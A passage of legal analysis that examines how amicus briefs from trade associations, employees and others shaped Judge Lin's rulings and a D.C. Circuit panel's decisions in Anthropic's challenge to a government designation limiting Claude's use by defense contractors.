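The briefs from the free speech coalition and the former national security officials are harder to assess. The coalition relied on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, and the former officials on *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the census case about pretext. Lin used both decisions, but they are leading cases on their subjects, and Anthropic's own lawyers would have been expected to know them. The shared citations alone therefore do not show whether she borrowed from the briefs. A close comparison of wording, like the one Collins and his colleagues made, might show whether she did.

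### What Lin kept in August

By August, Lin had the administrative record, more declarations and a new round of amicus briefs. In her summary judgment order for the Northern District of California, the only amici she cited were the employees and the trade associations.

Lin quoted the associations at length on terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and a "compliance crisis" among their members. The passage appears under the heading "The Undisputed Facts" in her order. She made clear that she was quoting an amicus brief, but putting the passage under that heading gives it more authority than an unsworn statement normally has.

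She also added words in brackets attributing these consequences to "the Challenged Actions", meaning Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation. This attribution was more precise than the evidence allowed, because the associations had not separated the effects of these actions from those of the Section 4713 designation, which she was not reviewing.

This is the clearest example in either order of what worried Larsen, but it probably did no harm. Lin cited two declarations from Anthropic for the more basic and undisputed fact that defense contractors had begun to reconsider using Claude, and added the associations' brief only as further support.

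Her use of the employees' brief barely changed. She quoted the same short phrases as in March, about "open deliberation", "professional debate" and "catastrophic misuse", and did not use the employees' June argument about the risks of autonomous weapons. To show that Anthropic's limits did not indicate disloyalty, she pointed to two years in which the department had accepted those limits and praised the company.

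She returned to both briefs when discussing chilled speech, which the government again did not dispute. In discussing the permanent injunction, she wrote that the measures "would have chilling effects that harm the general public", but named no amicus. She referred back to her earlier account of the harm, which includes the two briefs, so they supported the injunction indirectly.

Anthropic would almost certainly have won without the amicus briefs. Judge Lin ruled for it on free speech, due process and several administrative law grounds. She cited the briefs only to support one undisputed element of the free speech claim and to describe the damage. Without those citations, the parties' evidence and the law would still be enough to support each ruling.

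The briefs may have influenced Lin in ways she did not write down. Reading about alarmed software companies and retired officers may have made the case look larger than a dispute over one contract, which is how the government described it. In August she rejected that description, but her stated reason was that Anthropic's speech concerned the limits on the government's use of advanced AI. She did not mention the company's supporters.

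### Silence in Washington

The amici had their best opportunity in Washington at the stay stage, because the judges had to weigh the public interest. Twelve briefs described damage to people and institutions beyond Anthropic. But in April the panel weighed little beyond Anthropic's own losses and did not answer the trade associations and small developers, who had argued mainly that other companies were suffering too.

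The judges may have set this evidence aside because much of the reported disruption came from Hegseth's ban, which was not before them. An amicus brief that separated the harm caused by the designation from the harm caused by the ban would have been much harder to overlook. The associations tried to explain the designation's wide reach in April, but the panel had already refused the stay.

The public interest mattered less when the judges considered whether the designation was lawful. In the passages of the September opinion that lawyers and reporters have quoted most, Katsas and Rao respond to Anthropic and Henderson, Henderson responds to them, and none of the three judges credits an amicus with an argument. Henderson's conclusion that the law covers deceptive subversion is close to what the former judges and the Foundation for American Innovation had urged, but Anthropic itself had argued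 for a similar reading.

The amici may have had more effect on whether the D.C. Circuit could hear the case, a question on which the trade associations had described their members' experience. The associations may have helped persuade the judges that they could decide the case, which they did, ruling against Anthropic.
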